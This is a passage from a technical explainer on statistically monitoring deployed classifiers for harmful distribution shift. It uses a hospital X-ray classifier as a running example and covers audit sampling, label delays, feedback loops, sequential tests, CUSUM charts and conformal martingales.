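Suppose the hospital labels 200 bedside images and 200 others. It finds 24 errors in the bedside images (12%) and 8 in the others (4%). Bedside images make up a quarter of all images, so the estimated overall error rate is 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%. Dividing all 32 errors by 400 would give 8%, which is too high because bedside images make up half the sample.

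Stratifying guarantees enough labels for a small subgroup, but it often adds little precision to the overall estimate. If the hospital drew from the two strata in proportion to their size, the variance of the overall estimate would be only about 2% lower than with a simple random sample. The gain is large only if the strata have very different error rates.

### Samples weighted towards likely errors

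The hospital can also label more of the images that the classifier probably got wrong. A common guide is the classifier's own confidence, as Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, explain. An image's chance of selection in each draw, πᵢ, is proportional to one minus the confidence. The sample then contains too many errors, and the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator corrects for this by dividing each error by its selection probability:

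θ̂ = (1/(nN)) Σ zᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of images to choose from. If every image has the same chance, 1/N, the formula reduces to the simple average.

Suppose the classifier reads 10,000 X-rays over ten days. It is unsure about 2,000 of them and gets 25% of those wrong, and it is confident about the other 8,000 and gets 1.25% wrong, for a total of 600 errors, or 6%. The hospital makes each unsure image four times as likely to be sampled and draws 800 images. On average, the sample has 400 unsure images with 100 errors and 400 confident ones with five errors, so its raw error rate is about 13%. In the formula, each error on an unsure image adds 0.0005 to the estimate and each error on a confident image adds 0.002, so the estimate is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, or 6%. This estimate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 1,390 images, and the hospital gets more than twice as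 many errors to study as it would from a simple random sample of 800.

The gain depends on how well confidence predicts errors, and after a harmful shift, confidence may no longer predict them. If both groups had an error rate of 6%, the same 800 weighted labels would give an estimate only about as precise as 580 random ones would. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would vary more because a few confident errors would carry large weights. If the hospital excluded some images from sampling, such as those above 99% confidence, the estimate would miss their errors.

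An audit can also combine stratification and weighting. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, sampled from each stratum in proportion to its size and, within each stratum, favoured inputs that were likely errors. They simulated audits on six datasets. The table gives some of their results as relative efficiency, where 2 means half the mean squared error of a simple random sample with the same number of labels.

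| Dataset and error rate | Labels | Stratified | Weighted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Company data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The largest gains came where errors were rarest. On the breast cancer data, weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combination did not. On another set of digits with 80 labels, weighting alone did better, reaching 3.44 against 2.20 for the combination. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried several ways of forming strata and several strengths of weighting, and a hospital without labels could not know in advance which would work best. Their datasets stayed fixed during each simulation, so the results do not cover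 a shift that makes the classifier confidently wrong. A sensible compromise is to use part of the labeling budget on a simple random sample and the rest on inputs the classifier probably got wrong.

### When to buy labels: MLDemon

A hospital also has to decide when to label. The easiest policy is to label at a fixed rate, which wastes effort in stable periods. Another is to label only when the inputs look unusual, but concept shift can raise the error rate without changing the inputs. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) presents a monitoring method that combines the two. It always collects some labels and collects more when the inputs look unusual.

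The method computes an anomaly score for each new input and ranks that score against all earlier ones. In most of the experiments, the score compares the classifier's confidence on the latest 75 inputs with its confidence on the 75 before them. A high rank shortens the gap until the next label, and a low rank lengthens it. The labelling budget sets the minimum gap, and the error allowed in the accuracy estimate sets the maximum. The accuracy estimate is the average over the n most recent labels.

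If the user only wants to know whether accuracy is above a limit, the longest gap between labels is

(ℓ − √(ln(2/ε) / 2n)) / (½nΔ).

Here ε is the monitoring error that the user accepts, Δ is the most that accuracy can change from one input to the next, and ℓ is the distance between the estimated accuracy and the limit, or ε if that is larger. The square root accounts for sampling error, and the denominator for change while the labels come in. If n is 500, ε is 0.05 and accuracy can change by at most 0.1 percentage points per 1,000 images, the method needs one label every 157 images when estimated accuracy is ten points above the limit, and one every 37 when it is seven points above. The X-ray plan has a margin of only two points. Keeping ε within that margin would require averaging over more than 5,700 labels, so the guarantee is impractical for such a tight limit, although the method can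 run without it.

Ginart and colleagues compared MLDemon with a fixed schedule and with Request-and-Reverify, an earlier method that requests labels only after detecting an anomaly. They tested the methods on eight data streams with three measures of monitoring error, and scored each method on the trade-off between error and the number of labels used. MLDemon had the best score in 19 of the 24 comparisons and was at most about 22% worse than the best in the other five. On a stream of real emails classified as spam or not spam, MLDemon scored 0.26 for estimating accuracy, compared with 0.44 for Request-and-Reverify and 0.60 for the fixed schedule (lower is better). With few labels, MLDemon's average estimation error across the streams was about 20% lower than that of Request-and-Reverify.

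The comparison supports getting some labels even when nothing looks wrong. Ginart and colleagues also proved that a policy that requests labels only when it detects an anomaly can fail badly however slowly the data changes, while a fixed schedule and MLDemon cannot. But only three of the eight streams contained natural drift. For the others, the researchers mixed real photographs to imitate a shift or used artificial data. The method also assumes that experts always answer immediately and correctly.

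### Late and disputed labels

Some true labels take months to arrive. A radiologist can read an X-ray within minutes, but it may take a biopsy or a later scan to confirm whether a faint shadow was cancer. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation with 300 cases a day and an alarm set to go off when precision, the share of flags that were correct, dropped by more than 5%. With immediate labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. Delaying the labels by a week delayed the alarm by about a week. With delays of months to years, described in the paper as realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

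The wait for labels adds to the five weeks that the X-ray hospital needs to collect enough of them to detect a rise to 10%. If each label took another three months, the classifier would make about 1,800 more errors than the limit allows during those months. The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative, since an obvious pneumonia is confirmed sooner than a slow-growing tumour. The hospital can use radiologists' readings for the monthly audit and check them against later diagnoses, comparing each month's patients after the same length of follow-up.

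Experts also disagree about labels. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. An image that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might not be normal for a healthy young patient, and some changes are expected after an operation. One study they cite separated "normal" images from "unremarkable" ones, which could show minor findings.

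Even rare labelling mistakes matter when the classifier's own error rate is low. Suppose radiologists mislabel 2% of images at random. If the classifier's true error rate is 6%, the measured rate is 0.06 × 0.98 + 0.94 × 0.02, or 7.8%. If they mislabel 3%, it is 8.6%, above the hospital's 8% limit, although the classifier has not changed. Mistakes that the radiologists share with the classifier lower the measured rate, because the audit counts the classifier's wrong answers as correct. Having two radiologists label each image independently, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. It helps to record how often the first two disagree, because a rise in the measured error rate is weaker evidence that the classifier has got worse if disagreement rose in the same month.

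### Labels that exist only for some cases

Many organisations check only the cases that their classifier flags. In the X-ray service, radiologists read the 400 images a day marked as abnormal and find that 30 are normal, so 92.5% of the flags are correct. If the classifier starts to overlook small nodules, and the number of missed abnormal images doubles from 30 to 60 a day, it flags 370 images and 91.9% of the flags are correct. That percentage has barely changed, but the overall error rate has risen from 6% to 9%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and it arises whenever a test result influences who gets the definitive check, such as a biopsy. The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases, as in the UK proposal.

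The hospital can still label an old X-ray because the image is in its archive, but a lender cannot label a rejected loan application because nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a credit model only on accepted applicants overstates its performance, since these are the applicants it scored as least risky.

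How much statistics can help depends on why the labels are missing. If the lender decides only on recorded information, such as income, the labels are "missing at random", which means that acceptance is unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same records. The lender can then give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. This fails for types of applicant whom the lender never accepts, because no accepted applicants resemble them. If loan officers also act on information outside the records, such as a court judgment that the model does not use, the labels are "missing not at random". The accepted and rejected applicants then differ in ways that the lender cannot detect from the data.

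The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants a lender would otherwise reject. If the lender approved 2% of them, each would represent 50 people in the estimate, as in the weighted audit sample. The lender would lose money when some of them defaulted. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample from a real lender, which is rare in this field, and used it to test cheaper methods. One of these evaluates the model on accepted and rejected applicants together, using prior knowledge of how many rejected applicants would default to draw possible outcomes for them. Their results suggest that a lender using this method to choose its acceptance rate could raise profit by about 8%. The method still relies on an assumption about people whose outcomes nobody has seen, so a small random sample remains useful for checking that assumption.

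### When the classifier changes the outcome

A prediction can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of those cases. The records then show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%, and more effective treatment would make it appear even less accurate. Researchers call such predictions performative, and the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) covers ways to detect and monitor the effect.

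Monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment avoids counting outcomes that the alert changed, but the error rate or AUC among these patients can change even if the model is as good as before. They are mostly low-risk, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing untreated patients with the same predicted risk. For example, the monitor tracks how many untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event.

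They prove that this comparison can keep false alarms under control if either of two conditions holds:

- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. If doctors also act on other facts, the monitor must take those facts into account.
- Time-constant selection bias: doctors may use information that nobody records, but the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients with the same prediction stays the same over time.

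The constant bias cancels out when the monitor measures changes in risk. For example, suppose that 30% of all patients with a predicted risk of 30% would have the event without treatment. Doctors treat those who look sickest, so only 22% of the untreated patients have it. If the untreated figure later rises to 32% and the bias is still eight percentage points, the risk for all patients with that prediction has risen from 30% to 40%. The monitor underestimates both risks but measures the ten-point increase correctly. If the model also learns from new patients, the team has to keep the data for updating separate from the data for monitoring.

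Neither condition ensures that the monitor detects a problem quickly. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than when doctors trusted the model less, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the deterioration affected high-risk and low-risk patients equally, trust made little difference. In another simulation, doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model deteriorated, which broke the second condition and cut the chance of detection by 30%.

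Feng and colleagues also applied their method to a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained the model on operations from January 2018 to May 2019 and counted a patient as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The method is a version of the CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations until they cross a limit. The chart began to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm in late 2020.

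The researchers name three possible causes. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' general health. They could not tell from the data which was responsible. In a second test, they retrained the model after every ten patients and found no loss of calibration, although its AUC was only 0.63. Both tests used old records from a hospital where the calculator was not in use, so its predictions had not influenced treatment. The study shows that the method can detect a change in real data, but not that it works when doctors follow the predictions. Feng and colleagues assumed that the first condition held.

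### Comparing ways to monitor

In a follow-up study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compare several designs for this problem. They use a simulated model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the doctor decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. The study combines three alarm criteria with two sources of data, ordinary care and randomised treatment.

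| Criterion for an alarm | Assumptions with ordinary care | Assumptions with randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Too few of the model's positive or negative predictions are correct | No unrecorded reasons for treatment; each patient could receive either option | Each patient could receive either option |
| The same, within any chosen subgroup | The same | The same |
| Predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks in any subgroup | No unrecorded reasons for treatment | None |

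The designs based on correct predictions weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of receiving the treatment they got. An audit weighted towards likely errors uses the same correction. In ordinary care these chances are unknown, so the hospital first needs an extra study to estimate them. When doctors follow the model closely, almost no high-risk patients go without an appointment, so the weights become extreme.

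The twelve simulated settings differed in the size of the deterioration, which patients it affected, and whether it occurred among those with or without a follow-up appointment. Among the designs that corrected for treatment, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the problem. A naive monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest when all patients were affected, but among the slowest in some other settings. Its speed was partly accidental, because the share of positive predictions that were correct had already dropped when doctors started using the model, before anything had gone wrong.

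Randomising treatment sped up detection when the model deteriorated for patients with an appointment, who were less common in the ordinary-care data, and slowed it down otherwise. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme predictions with ordinary-care data is a reasonable choice for this model, since it needs neither randomisation nor a preliminary study. But an alarm from that check is harder to interpret, because it may come from one very small subgroup or from a model that was badly calibrated from the start. The result also depends on doctors having no unrecorded reasons for their decisions, which a hospital cannot verify from its data.

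### People who adapt to the classifier

Spammers, malware writers and people who try to misuse AI products respond to the filters that block them. Those who are blocked change their approach or give up, while those who get through carry on. Ordinary drift can raise or lower the error rate, but drift caused by these responses shifts the traffic towards inputs the filter misses. An old audit sample then understates the current error rate, even if it was drawn at random and labelled correctly.

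*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests the monitoring of safety classifiers with simulated traffic of this type. One new kind of harmful content is added to ordinary traffic and rises steadily to 30% of the total, while the audit grows from 300 to 1,200 labels. Labels collected early in the rise can understate the current error rate. Suppose a filter misclassifies 2% of ordinary traffic and 60% of the new kind. When the new kind makes up 1% of traffic, the overall error rate is 2.6%, and a random sample of 300 contains about three examples of it. At 30%, the error rate is 19.4%, but an audit spread evenly over the whole rise would give an estimate of 10.7%, little more than half the current rate.

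Sampling more heavily from cases where the filter is uncertain may not help, because the filter is often confident about the misuse it misses, so that misuse rarely enters the sample. Complaints are a poor substitute for an audit because users have reason to report harmless requests that were blocked, but not their own successful misuse. The operator therefore needs frequent random samples of the traffic that the filter lets through, and should calculate the current error rate from recent labels only.

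New labels also have to come from inputs the classifier was not trained on. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, the ordinary traffic included training examples for one of the three classifiers, which probably made that classifier miss less than it would on new traffic. The same problem arises when an operator updates a filter with its audit labels and then tests the new version on them. The study avoids this by setting aside 300 more labels to test each proposed update.

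## Testing for a rise in errors again and again

Suppose the X-ray hospital tests every week whether the classifier's error rate has passed 8%. It uses fresh labels each time and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the true rate stays at exactly 8%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent tests is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms are likely to take a real alarm less seriously.

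False alarms still build up, though more slowly, if each weekly test uses all the labels collected so far instead of only that week's. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated yes-or-no outcomes whose true mean was 0.6. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound, with a 10% chance of being above the true mean, at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. At any single sample size, the bound was too high in no more than 10% of runs, but the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once soon exceeded 10%.

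The hospital could instead divide the 5% among the 52 tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%, but each test then needs much stronger evidence, and monitoring without an end date has no fixed number of tests to divide by. Shrinking shares, such as 6δ/(π²i²) for test number i, add up to δ over an unlimited number of tests. This correction ignores the overlap between successive tests, so in the same simulation it gave looser bounds than a method designed for continuous checking.

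### Bounds that stay valid at every check

A sequential test lets staff check the result after every new label. Its false-alarm probability δ covers the whole period of monitoring, however long. If there has been no harmful shift,

P(an alarm at any time t ≥ 1) ≤ δ.

The corresponding estimate is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each label. With probability 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain the true value. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only for a single sample size chosen in advance.

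Many sequential tests take the form of a bet against the claim that the classifier is good enough. The bettor starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on each label. In the version used by Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, each label multiplies the money by

1 + λ(L − τ),

where L is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, τ is the limit on the risk, and λ sets the size of the stake. With a limit of 8% and λ = 0.272, an error multiplies the money by 1.25 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.978. If the true error rate is 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.25 + 0.92 × 0.978 = 1, so the game is fair. At any lower rate the bettor loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units in such a game is at most δ. If the hospital raises the alarm at 20 units, the chance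 that it ever has a false alarm is at most 5%, even if staff check after every image.

The same betting game produces a confidence sequence. The software bets against every possible error rate at once and rules out a rate once the money from betting against it reaches 1/δ. The lowest remaining rate is a lower confidence bound on the true error rate.

### An alarm for a harmful rise

The 8% limit in the X-ray plan adds a tolerance of two percentage points to the 6% measured at release, which is itself an estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows for uncertainty in both the reference risk and the current risk:

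1. Choose a loss with bounded values, a tolerance ε and a total false-alarm probability δ. Split δ into δ_S for the reference set and δ_T for the current data. With δ = 5%, each part can be 2.5%.
2. From the reference set, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the reference risk. The probability that U is too low must be at most δ_S. This calculation happens only once, so an ordinary bound is enough.
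3. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound L_t on the current risk from a confidence sequence. The probability that L_t is ever too high must be at most δ_T.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε. Until then, keep collecting labels.

The proof of the false-alarm guarantee takes only a few lines. Suppose the shift is benign, so that R(now) ≤ R(reference) + ε. If both bounds are correct, then

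L_t ≤ R(now) ≤ R(reference) + ε ≤ U + ε,

and there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires at least one wrong bound. U is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T, so the chance of a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T = δ. Nothing in the argument depends on how the classifier works or on the kind of shift, which suits an opaque model. It does depend on correct labels for a representative sample of current cases.

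The method can separate harmful changes from ones that merely look bad. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, set a tolerance of 10%, and fed it distorted images in batches of 50. They did 50 runs per distortion, and moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently did harm. To a person, it is arguably the mildest of the distortions they tried, which included motion blur and a zigzag line across the digit.

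### How the bounds affect detection delay

The choice of bound in step 2 noticeably affects the alarm line. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1, adds √(ln(1/δ_S) / 2n) to the measured risk. For 2,000 images and δ_S = 2.5%, that is about 3.0 percentage points. The upper bound on the reference error rate is then 9.0%, and adding the tolerance puts the alarm line at about 11.0%. An exact binomial bound accounts for the fact that the measured error rate varies less between samples when errors are rare. It adds only about 1.1 points, which puts the alarm line at about 9.1%.

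The effect on delay follows from a formula for the cost of evidence that Cao also uses. If the error rate rises to r and the alarm line is τ, even an efficient sequential test needs on average about

ln(1/δ) / kl(r, τ) labels, where kl(r, τ) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl, measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates. The table applies the formula to a rise present from the start of monitoring, with 50 labels a day. The first two rows use 2.5% for the current data. The last row uses the full 5%, because there is no reference risk to estimate with a fixed limit.

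| Comparison | Alarm line | Rise to 10% | Rise to 12% | Rise to 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference risk with Hoeffding's bound | 11.0% | No reliable alarm | 8,100 labels (160 days) | 890 (18 days) |
| Reference risk with exact binomial bound | 9.1% | 8,300 (170 days) | 810 (16 days) | 300 (6 days) |
| Fixed limit | 8.0% | 1,200 (24 days) | 310 (6 days) | 150 (3 days) |

So Hoeffding's bound, which is easier to calculate, would delay the alarm for a rise to 12% by nearly five months. A larger reference set also allows earlier detection. With 10,000 reference images and the same 6% error rate, the exact bound would put the alarm line at about 8.5%, and detecting a rise to 10% would take about 2,600 labels instead of 8,300.

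The X-ray claim sets a fixed limit of 8%, so the hospital can use the last row, and Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method also works with an absolute limit. The 1,200 labels are an average. In about one run in ten, the alarm would need more than 2,400 labels, whereas the single test in the monitoring plan detects nine in ten such rises with 1,700. Continuous checking therefore shortens the typical wait but lengthens the longest ones. Real tests also need somewhat more labels than these figures, which assume the ideal stake for the rise that occurs.

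### Late failures and CUSUM charts

A classifier that has worked well for months creates another difficulty. When the risk changes over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas's lower bound applies to the running risk, the average since monitoring began:

R̄(t) = (1/t) Σ Rᵢ, for i from 1 to t.

Suppose the X-ray classifier has an error rate of 6% for 200 days and 12% from then on. The running risk passes 8% only 100 days after the rise, and it passes the alarm line of 9.1% about 220 days after the rise. In the first 100 days at the higher rate, the classifier makes 4,000 more errors than the plan allows, but the lack of an alarm is technically correct because the running risk has not exceeded its limit.

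*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) replaces the hypothesis about average risk with a stricter one, that the risk is within the limit at every time step. A recent failure then counts as a violation however good the earlier record was. The stricter hypothesis alone does not make the alarm quick, because a bettor who has staked the same share of their money on errors each day through 200 good days has lost almost all of it, and must win it back before the alarm can go off.

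A CUSUM chart removes this handicap. If Mₜ is the multiplier for label t, the chart follows

Uₜ = Mₜ × max(1, Uₜ₋₁),

so the bettor never begins a round with less than one unit. On a logarithmic scale, with the stakes from the earlier example, the chart rises by 0.91 for every error, falls by 0.09 for every correct answer and restarts from zero whenever it would drop lower. It tends to stay low while the error rate is below about 9% and to climb when the rate is higher. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another way to discount the past, which is to start a new sequential test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them does. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the money from bets begun at every past time.

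A test that is restarted indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm. The guarantee therefore changes from a small lifetime chance of a false alarm to a long average time before one. For restarted tests at level δ, that average is at least 1/δ observations. At δ = 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 labels, less than half a day's work in the X-ray service. Guaranteeing an average of at least two years, or 36,500 labels, requires δ = 1/36,500.

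For the CUSUM chart above, this means an alarm limit of about 43. Starting from zero, the chart reaches that limit in about 28 days if the error rate rises to 12%, and in about 83 days if it rises to 10%. These delays are the same whether the failure starts in the first week or the third year. If the hospital accepted a false alarm every six months, the limit would drop to 37, and the delay at a 12% error rate would drop from 28 days to 25. Delay grows only with the logarithm of the time to a false alarm, so it makes little sense to tolerate frequent false alarms for faster detection.

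The average time to a false alarm can be misleading. Cao constructs a monitor that raises an alarm immediately in most deployments but only after an extremely long time in the rest. If 99 hospitals in 100 had a false alarm on the first day and the other went 200 years without one, the average would still be two years. A plan should therefore also limit the chance of a false alarm in an initial period. Betting versions of CUSUM do this automatically. When they average at least 36,500 labels before a false alarm, the chance of one in the first 1,500 labels, or 30 days, is at most about 4%.

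Cao's main result concerns organisations that can label very few cases. If a monitor labels one case in 100, a change just after a label goes unseen for 99 cases. Cao proves that every schedule based only on past labels has a wait of about this length in the worst case, but that a schedule that also reacts to unusual inputs can avoid it. However, a harmless change in the inputs may then trigger a request for nearly every label. The X-ray service labels one image in 20, so it waits less than an hour for the next label, and the time needed to gather evidence matters far more.

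### Conformal test martingales

Some sequential tests check for any change in the data rather than a rise in risk, but the data can change without risk rising. In Cao's experiments with an income classifier, South Dakota and Washington, DC, differed from California by similar amounts in their average inputs, but the error rate was 27.8% in South Dakota and 14.9% in Washington, DC, compared with 17.1% in California.

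A conformal test martingale is a sequential test of whether the order of the cases matters. The software gives each new labelled case a strangeness score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class. It then calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of cases at least as strange as the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order would have been equally likely, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor stakes money on the p-values being too small or too large. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) build their tests from bets that multiply the money by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.03 multiplies the money by 1.47 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The bets are fair as long as the cases remain exchangeable, so if the alarm is set to go off when the money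 reaches 100 times its starting amount, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested an earlier form of the method on simulated label shifts. It missed a harmful shift that was already present at the first case, because nothing changed after that. When 100 ordinary cases came first, it detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although the shift lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Gradual drifts produced similar curves whether they were harmful or benign. The evidence can also fade as the shifted data become the baseline. Starting from a labelled calibration set, as Prinster and colleagues do, gives the test a fixed point of comparison and should make it less likely to miss shifts that are present from the first case.

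WATCH is designed to ignore mild covariate shifts. It uses a second model to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, w(x) = P(x now) / P(x before), and weights the older cases accordingly when computing the p-value. If the estimate is right and the relation between inputs and true labels has not changed, the p-values are again spread evenly and the money does not grow. The weighted test raises an alarm for a concept shift, or for inputs so unfamiliar that the weights cannot correct for them. A separate martingale tests for changes in the inputs alone. Prinster and colleagues diagnose a concept shift if only the weighted test raises an alarm, and an extreme covariate shift if both tests do. This is a reasonable first guess, but the input test can miss a subtle covariate shift, and both kinds of shift can occur together.

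Prinster and colleagues introduced a benign covariate shift into medical expenditure data after 500 of 3,000 cases. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm and the weighted one did not. They also compared how quickly their method and those of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected harmful concept shifts. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in number of cases.

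| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas, sequential test | Weighted martingale with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The sequential tests in the second and third columns had a 1% lifetime chance of a false alarm, and the methods with restarts averaged 20,000 cases before a false alarm. Much of the martingale's advantage disappears once both methods restart. The two methods also test for different things. Even with the tolerance set to zero, as Prinster and colleagues set it, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has to show that the risk has risen, whereas the martingale needs only a change in the scores. The models in these tests predicted quantities, with an interval around each prediction, and the risk was the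 share of true values outside the interval.

That set-up limits what a hospital can infer from the absence of an alarm. WATCH adjusts its intervals to the new inputs, so they remain reliable after a covariate shift, but a classifier with a fixed threshold makes no such adjustment. If the share of bedside X-rays rose from a quarter to three quarters, the classifier's error rate would rise from 6% to 10%. A weighted martingale with accurate weights would account for this covariate shift and raise no alarm, so the hospital would still need a test of the error rate.

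Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their theory. They originally stated that their weighted p-values were always independent of one another, which the betting argument requires, but later found a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem adds a condition on how a shift may depend on the order of past cases. Their covariate-shift test meets this condition, so the experiments remain valid, but anyone adapting the method to other shifts has to check that the condition still holds.

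### Correcting machine-made labels with a few true ones

When true labels are scarce, a second model can label the remaining cases, and the true labels can correct its mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine this idea with Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm. In words, their estimate of the current risk is

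η × (machine-measured risk on unlabelled cases) + (true risk on labelled cases) − η × (machine-measured risk on labelled cases),

where η controls how much weight the machine-made labels receive.

Suppose η is 1 and the X-ray hospital labels 1,500 images in a month. The classifier's error rate on these images is 7% according to the radiologists and 11.5% according to the second model. On the other 28,500 images, the error rate is 10.5% according to the second model. The estimate is 10.5% + 7% − 11.5% = 6%. The labelled images were apparently harder than the rest, and the formula corrects for that. If the labelled images are a random sample, the two machine-measured terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, but a bad one can make it less precise if η is too large. Zhang and colleagues therefore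 use earlier data to choose η in proportion to how closely the machine-measured losses follow the true ones.

In their experiments, each time step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. They gradually added noise to photographs that a neural network had to classify, until the running risk passed its limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 on average, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no labels gave no alarm during the test. When they used a different loss and took the labels from the monitored network itself, the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 790, respectively.

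They also monitored a language model answering multiple-choice and similar questions that became harder from step 200. The running risk passed the limit at about step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with machine-made labels and 530 without. With a fixed η, the alarm came at step 528 on average with the weakest labelling model and 461 with the strongest. Choosing η from the data brought these averages down to 509 and 450. In the image task, when the labelling model was inaccurate, choosing η from the data worked about as well as using true labels alone, while a fixed η could do worse.

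These gains are modest, at about 12% to 20% of the delay in the main comparisons. The experiments also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which a hospital would probably find too high. A stricter setting would delay all the alarms. To detect lasting deterioration, Zhang and colleagues track the running risk, so their method also reacts slowly when a failure follows a long good period.

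Their approximate formula for detection delay shows when a second model is worth having. If the X-ray service has an alarm line of 9.1% and its error rate rises to 12% at the start of monitoring, detecting the rise from true labels alone would take about 1,100 labels, or 22 days, with the particular bound that Zhang and colleagues use. Adding a second model that is right on 95% of the images, with mistakes unrelated to the classifier's, reduces the delay to about 740 labels, or 15 days. If the second model instead repeats half of the classifier's mistakes, the delay is about 1,060 labels, so almost all of the gain is lost. Two models trained on similar images may well share that many mistakes.

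The hospital should also enter labels into this bound one at a time, not as daily averages. The bound treats each entry as a single observation between 0 and 1, even if it is the average of 50 labels, so it doesn't account for how much less an average varies than a single label. With daily averages, the hospital would need at least 128 days to detect the same rise.

### Should statistically valid monitoring be standard?

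Dolin and colleagues argue that statistically valid monitoring should be standard, at least for AI that makes diagnoses or predictions in healthcare. By "statistically valid" they mean methods with explicit limits on error rates, stated assumptions and reproducible results. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They say much of the existing monitoring consists of occasional manual checks by clinicians, who may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients.

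This demand is sound, because a hospital that has written down its false-alarm rate, its tolerance and the rise it can detect can defend its decision to act or wait, and an outsider can check that decision. Without those figures, two managers can look at the same dashboard and reach opposite conclusions. However, the tests that Dolin and colleagues recommend do not fully meet their own standard for continuous use. Most, such as the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compare one sample from before release with one from after, and their false-alarm rate holds only for that single comparison. A hospital that repeated one every week would again have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Dolin and colleagues mention sequential two-sample tests as a direction for research.

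They also class CUSUM charts as heuristics rather than formal tests. That is fair for a chart whose limit is set by habit, but the betting version has a proven minimum average time to a false alarm. They object to conformal martingales because hospital data are rarely exchangeable, since patients, sites and treatments are correlated over time. This is a real weakness, but their own two-sample tests make the stronger assumption that cases are independent and come from a fixed distribution.

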